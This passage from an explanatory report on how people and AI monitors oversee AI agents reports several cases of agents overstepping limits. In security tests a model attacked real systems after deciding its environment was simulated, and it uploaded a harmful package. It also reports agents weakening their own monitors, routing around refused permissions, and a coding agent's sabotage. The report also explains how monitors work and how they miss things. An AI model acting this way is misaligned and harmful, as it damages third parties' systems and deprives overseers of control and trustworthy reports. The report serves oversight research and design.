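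This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. Finding them again is weak evidence of how many unknown incidents it would catch. Planting made-up incidents that the designers had not seen would be a better test. The incidents are also rare, which creates the base-rate problem familiar from plant alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 of these transcripts would give about 48,000 false alarms for four real cases.

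All four incidents happened in security tests by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. It attacked real systems, apparently because it misunderstood where it was. But in one case, described by Virtualization Review (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 said that the internet might be real and that its next step would then be a real attack. It went ahead after concluding that the environment was simulated, partly because it took the system's date, 2026, as a sign of staging.

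Anthropic then tested this explanation by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic reports that the model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The edited transcript may not have fully convinced the model, but the result suggests that a mistaken belief was not the only cause and that better information about the environment is not enough to prevent the attacks.

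Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop it and never hid what they had done. The company considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

One signal had come from outside, when the security system of PyPI, a public library of Python code, automatically removed a harmful software package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. As with the false police tip, an ordinary filter caught the unwanted material. But removing a package does not necessarily reveal that an AI agent made it, or what else the agent did.

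Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that now works while a test is running. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Where the time went

In the Medicare case and the four security tests, the companies found the problem by going back through stored records. Even very detailed records don't help a supervisor until someone reads them. Unlike the refinery operators at Toledo, who had too many alarms, these agents' supervisors seem to have had none that made them look.

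Shi and DiFranzo found a similar imbalance in public descriptions of agent systems. Of the 63 research papers, technical documents and other sources they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent before it acted, and only four described a check that was clearly independent of the agent. They chose sources rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls they don't describe publicly.

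Faster review would have helped in both incidents. At the Medicare portal, a review the next morning would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but Services Australia could have fixed the weakness in June instead of September. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident lasted five days, so a daily review could have allowed people to stop the agent partway through. OpenAI has also reported that some agents weakened the systems meant to monitor them, so the absence of an alert does not prove that an agent has behaved well.

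### Cases that companies choose to publish

Readers can't use these delays to estimate how long detection usually takes. A case becomes public only if someone finds it and either the company or the affected organisation discloses it. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents. Automatic checks stop 90 of them within seconds, and the company doesn't report those. Staff find another five after three months, which the company does report, and nobody ever finds the last five. Readers of the five published reports would conclude that detection takes three months, when it took seconds in 90 cases and never happened in five.

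The cases also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. There were four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, but many of the agents in those transcripts had no internet access and so could not have broken into anything. A useful rate would count only the runs in which the agent could have done harm. Most of the cases also come from tests and internal work, some of it without the safeguards on public models. Customers' agents may therefore fail less often, but their failures may be harder to find if nobody searches the records as thoroughly.

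Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in these accounts because they searched their records and published some of what they found. A developer that has published nothing may have safer agents, or it may not have searched its records.

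## Applying the guidance to people who supervise AI agents

Researchers who study how people supervise AI agents often borrow from work on plants and aircraft. Their reasoning is an argument from analogy:

1. A person who supervises an agent does much the same work as a control-room operator: setting goals, watching and stepping in when necessary.
2. Guidance on alarms, displays, limits and training helps control-room operators.
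3. It helps them partly because plants have five features. Measurements have a known normal range, instruments work independently of the controller, the plant has a safe state, operators have enough time to act, and designers can anticipate the main faults.
4. Agents have these features too.
5. The guidance will therefore help people who supervise agents.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Agents differ in which features they have, so a company should check all five premises before it copies a refinery's methods.

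### Testing the analogy

A drum's level has a normal range, so an alarm can mark a departure from it. But most agents do a different task each time, and nobody knows in advance how many files a bug fix should change. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that control theory requires a known system and enough feedback. They argue that nobody can design controls to limit failures if the context changes or the system's scope of action is unbounded. Alarms based on normal behaviour therefore suit only agents that repeat a narrow job, such as updating the same price list every night. A company can still limit the money other agents spend or the records they delete, but an agent can obey these limits and still do the wrong thing. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were allowed but did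 more than they were asked.

A level sensor takes its reading independently of the controller, but an agent often reports on its own work. Designers can give supervisors independent evidence, such as the harness's list of changed files or a bank statement that shows whether a payment was made. The guidance on independent instruments is even more important for agents than in a plant because, unlike a broken sensor, an agent can give a convincing explanation for a false report.

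An agent that edits a copy of a program has a better safe state than a refinery, since a person can stop it at any moment and restore the copy exactly. An agent that has leaked a password has no safe state to return to, and one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The user also needs a way to stop the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found five that users could not easily interrupt or redirect after sending a request.

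An agent can delete a database faster than a person can read the command. Such actions need an automatic safeguard, as a fast-filling drum does. But software, unlike an aircraft, can often wait. If an agent pauses before making a payment, its supervisor has as long as necessary to review it, though this causes some delay. Holding every outgoing email for ten minutes also gives the supervisor time to act.

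Nobody can anticipate everything an agent might do wrong. The nuclear industry faced a smaller version of this problem and wrote procedures that protect vital functions whatever the fault. A company can similarly list what an agent must never damage, such as backups or other people's systems, without predicting how the damage would happen. The protection has to cover every route to the damage, because agents look for another way when someone refuses them permission. Giving the agent an account that can't delete anything is therefore stronger protection than forbidding one delete command.

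*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that supervisors should do more before the agent starts. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse. The paper proposes that the person set rules, values and conditions for when the agent should ask for help, then inspect the results and revise the rules. The argument is philosophical, and the method is untested. It also depends on good rules, since the agent could follow them all and still send a confidential draft to someone nobody had thought to exclude.

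### Approval fatigue

The usual safeguard for agents is the approval prompt, a request for permission before the agent acts. People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

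A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

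The testers had little to lose because the project was not their own, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate fatigue if the people who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest. But even early in a session, about five out of six testers approved the command.

Prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of those, users let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on files (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

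*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to review actions more often can make an agent less safe. In an invented example, one of an agent's 300 actions is dangerous. If the agent asks about all 300, a tired reviewer may have a 5% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If software instead picks five actions for review, it may leave out the dangerous one 20% of the time, but a fresh reviewer who stops half the dangerous actions they see would still catch it 40% of the time overall.

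### One person and 20 agents

Suppose one person supervises 20 coding agents and each asks for permission 12 times an hour. The person receives 240 prompts an hour, or 40 every 10 minutes, which is four times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. That leaves 15 seconds for each decision. If a proper check takes a minute, each hour's prompts take four hours to check.

Now suppose software sorts the requests first. It allows 200 because they are easy to undo, blocks 10 and sends 30 to an AI check, which allows 24 and leaves six for the person. Six an hour is about the alarm rate EEMUA recommends for normal operation. Each takes three minutes because these are the harder cases. The person also has to review finished work. If each agent completes a job every two hours and a review takes 15 minutes, the 20 agents create 150 minutes of review work every hour.

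| Per hour, for 20 agents | A prompt for every action | Prompts sorted first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that reach the person | 240 | 6 |
| Time available for each, with no other work | 15 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Time needed for prompts | 240 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Time needed to review finished work | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Total work | 390 minutes | 168 minutes |

Sorting the prompts removes most of the interruptions, but 20 agents still create enough work for almost three people. One person could keep up with about seven agents, and only if the work arrived evenly. If a shared login expired and all 20 agents asked for help at once, the last would wait 57 minutes for an answer. Grouping the requests into one question would avoid this queue.

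In practice, developers supervise far fewer agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people with extensive experience of running several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three agents, although one participant described giving small, separate jobs to 20. A person can't read everything that even one agent writes. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements that coding agents write six to nine times faster than an average adult reads.

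### Sorting alerts before they reach a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. This resembles alarm rationalisation because, in both, someone decides in advance which events deserve a person's attention.

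For a request to delete files, the rules might be as follows:

| Request | Response | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files the agent created today | Allow | An entry in the log |
| Delete older project files | Ask | "Deletes 214 files, 12 of them without a backup" |
| Delete backups | Block | An alert if the agent tries again |

The middle row needs the most care. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that rules users wrote in advance blocked fewer actions that went beyond the task than asking users each time did. Of the 148 such actions that ran under the rules, 15 ran automatically and users approved the other 133 when the agent asked. An "ask" rule postpones the decision without making it easier. A better rule would also tell the person what to check, such as whether anyone else uses the files, just as a good alarm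 comes with written instructions for responding to it.

### Overviews of what agents are doing

Developers who supervise agents already spend much of their effort on planning and reviewing. Park and colleagues observed 19 developers and then analyzed 102 Reddit discussions. In an initial sample of 30 discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 concerned reviewing finished work, 204 planning and only 73 monitoring an agent while it ran. The counts measure what people wrote about rather than how they spent their time, and the researchers chose discussions that contained a lot about supervision. The developers they observed alternated between watching the agent and doing something else, and one mentioned watching YouTube.

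Many of the Reddit developers wrote detailed plans to try to reduce later supervision. Some listed the files the agent could change and what it must not touch. Others had a second AI model criticise the plan before work began. A plan also gives the supervisor something to compare the work with, which partly makes up for the lack of a normal range.

An overview display based on the plan might show each agent's goal, current step, changes outside the planned files, money spent and time since the last real progress. The harness should supply these facts, and the agent's own summary should appear beside them. Selecting an agent should bring up the evidence, as selecting a process unit does on the ASM Consortium's displays.

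ParallelPilot is a tool of this kind, with a planning screen, logs and a live dashboard. Sixteen developers each worked on two small six-job projects for up to 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
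| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, although 16 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The developers completed 63% more jobs per minute, but they did not have to review the code, so we can't tell from the study whether they also missed more errors. The tool helped plan the work as well as display it, so the dashboard may account for only part of the gain.

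In the Halden experiment with nuclear crews, better displays similarly helped with detection but not with what came afterwards. Some ParallelPilot users thought that tracking agents by hand had helped them remember the work, and one reported "not thinking as hard" with the tool. Designers may therefore need to keep some of the effort that builds understanding, for example by asking the developer to compare an important change with the plan.

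### Automatic limits, checkpoints and undo

Automatic limits stop an agent without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. In Claude Code's auto mode, software checks risky actions in place of the user. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

A limit can also control how much work an agent puts at risk. Suppose an agent updates 600 customer records an hour. If it must stop for a check after every 50, a repeated mistake can damage at most 50 records before the next check. The checks come every five minutes, so another program should do the routine ones and alert a person only if the totals look wrong. The agent must not be able to change the limit or switch off the check.

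Checkpoints are saved copies that the supervisor can restore. They work well for a program that only the agent is editing. In a live database, restoring the 10 a.m. copy at 10:30 would also erase half an hour of customers' orders, so the system needs a way to reverse only the agent's changes. Staff should test this method before they need it. Restoring a checkpoint cannot recall an email, so the agent should hold messages and payments in a queue until they pass a check.

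*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. That information should come from the backup system, because the agent may be wrong about it, as Replit's agent was.

### When to take control and when to give it back

Yan and colleagues used their finding that agents' errors cluster to build a mathematical model of when a person should take control. The model switches between a person who works with AI help and an agent that works alone. It also chooses how carefully the person checks. In simplified form, it tries to maximise:

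final quality + progress on the way − cost of work and checking − penalty for instability − cost of handovers

In the model, a takeover is more urgent after several errors. The person may stay in charge even after the project looks healthy again, because the recent errors still raise the risk of new ones. In the earlier example of clustered errors, an eighth of the extra risk would remain if the person waited an hour before giving control back.

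In simulations, this approach did better on average than leaving either the person or the agent in control throughout. But the right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began with the agent in charge, the person had control 0.9% of the time when errors triggered further errors at half the baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at 1.5 times it. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company would have to measure these quantities for its own agents before using the model to set a schedule.

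The model assumes prompt detection, which the Medicare case lacked. It also assumes that checking makes further errors less likely, and it does not account for the person getting tired. Takeovers happen at random times, and the model controls only their average timing, so Yan and colleagues exclude emergency stops from it.

A good summary makes it easier for a person to take control from an agent. The summary should include the goal, what the agent changed, what failed, what is still running and how long the present state will stay safe. The harness should write the factual parts where possible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring the time until a person acknowledges a handover separately from the time until they have competent control. The same difference appears in studies of drivers, who can press a pedal before they understand the traffic.

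The agent needs a summary too when it gets control back. If the person renamed a file in the meantime, the agent may still be using the old name.

### Drills with planted faults

A supervisor who rarely sees a dangerous request gets little practice at refusing one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes tests in which reviewers receive harmless but incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. These tests should appear among normal requests at unpredictable times. Supervisors should learn afterwards what they missed, because practice without feedback may not improve detection. Some tests should also make the supervisor take over from an agent whose summary is wrong.

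Each supervisor's results will be uncertain for a long time. With six prompts an hour and one planted fault in every 100, a supervisor encounters about 24 planted faults in ten 40-hour weeks. Someone who catches 18 of them has a measured rate of 75%, but their true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 88%. The company will learn more from results pooled across supervisors, which can also show which kinds of fault people overlook. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed faults to trigger a break or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

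### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues argued that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents gradually lose the attention, judgment and expertise that supervision requires. Their argument extends Bainbridge's work on automation to people whose job is largely to approve an agent's actions.

Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who feel distant from the code they review, research that links long use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They report no new experiment. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, and they infer that supervising agents will similarly weaken the ability to supervise. That may be wrong for some skills. For example, a developer who reviews agents' code all day may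 get worse at writing code but better at finding errors in it.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce more such summaries. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, gives the objection some support with data from Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets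 this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing. But users who have switched off approval prompts can step in only by interrupting, and the figures don't show whether they did so at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no display removes the need for breaks, rotation and regular work without AI. The right remedy depends on what the supervisor has lost. A break can help a tired reviewer, but a developer who no longer understands the code needs practice. Settling the larger claim would take a study that followed similar workers for months, some supervising agents and others not, and tested both groups on the same planted errors.

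### Letting AI do most of the watching

Mitchell and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated the advances needed for well-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary, as others hope it will. A more practical proposal is to keep people responsible but have AI monitors do most of the watching. A monitor can check every action within seconds, and its attention doesn't fade after 50 prompts.

Anthropic's experiment strongly supports this view. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%, while interrupting people as often as before.

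The check does less well on agents' real mistakes. In a separate test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

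False alarms are less of a problem here than in a control room. The check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, the 240 actions an hour in the earlier example would produce about one false block an hour. When blocked, the agent usually tries another approach, so the designers can set a much more sensitive threshold than they could if every block interrupted a person.

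Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

A monitor should depend as little as possible on the agent it watches. Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. Including the explanations and the results of actions made the check worse at catching actions that users had not authorised. But Anthropic makes both the agent and the monitor, and similar models may miss the same problems. A company facing large potential losses could add a monitor from another developer and some fixed rules that don't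 use AI.

A monitor should block dangerous actions until someone has investigated, because people may accept them even after a warning. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

These results support giving AI monitors most of the checking of individual actions. People are more useful for decisions that require knowing what the user or company wants. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A user may have rejected a plan only because they had changed their mind, but the rejection suggests they had thought about the plan. People should also inspect random samples of the actions the monitor allows, and plant faults to test the monitor. Anthropic still recommends human review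 for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The requirement would normally cover an agent that ranks applicants but not one that fixes bugs in a shopping website.

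The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". For an agent, a button that leaves a payment or database change half finished might not meet this requirement. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

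The law sets no maximum number of prompts per hour and no minimum share of errors a person must catch. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a record of thousands of approvals is poor evidence of effective oversight, and drill results are much better.

Under the Act's 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

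More detailed requirements are due in prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Following it will be voluntary. But if the European Commission lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.
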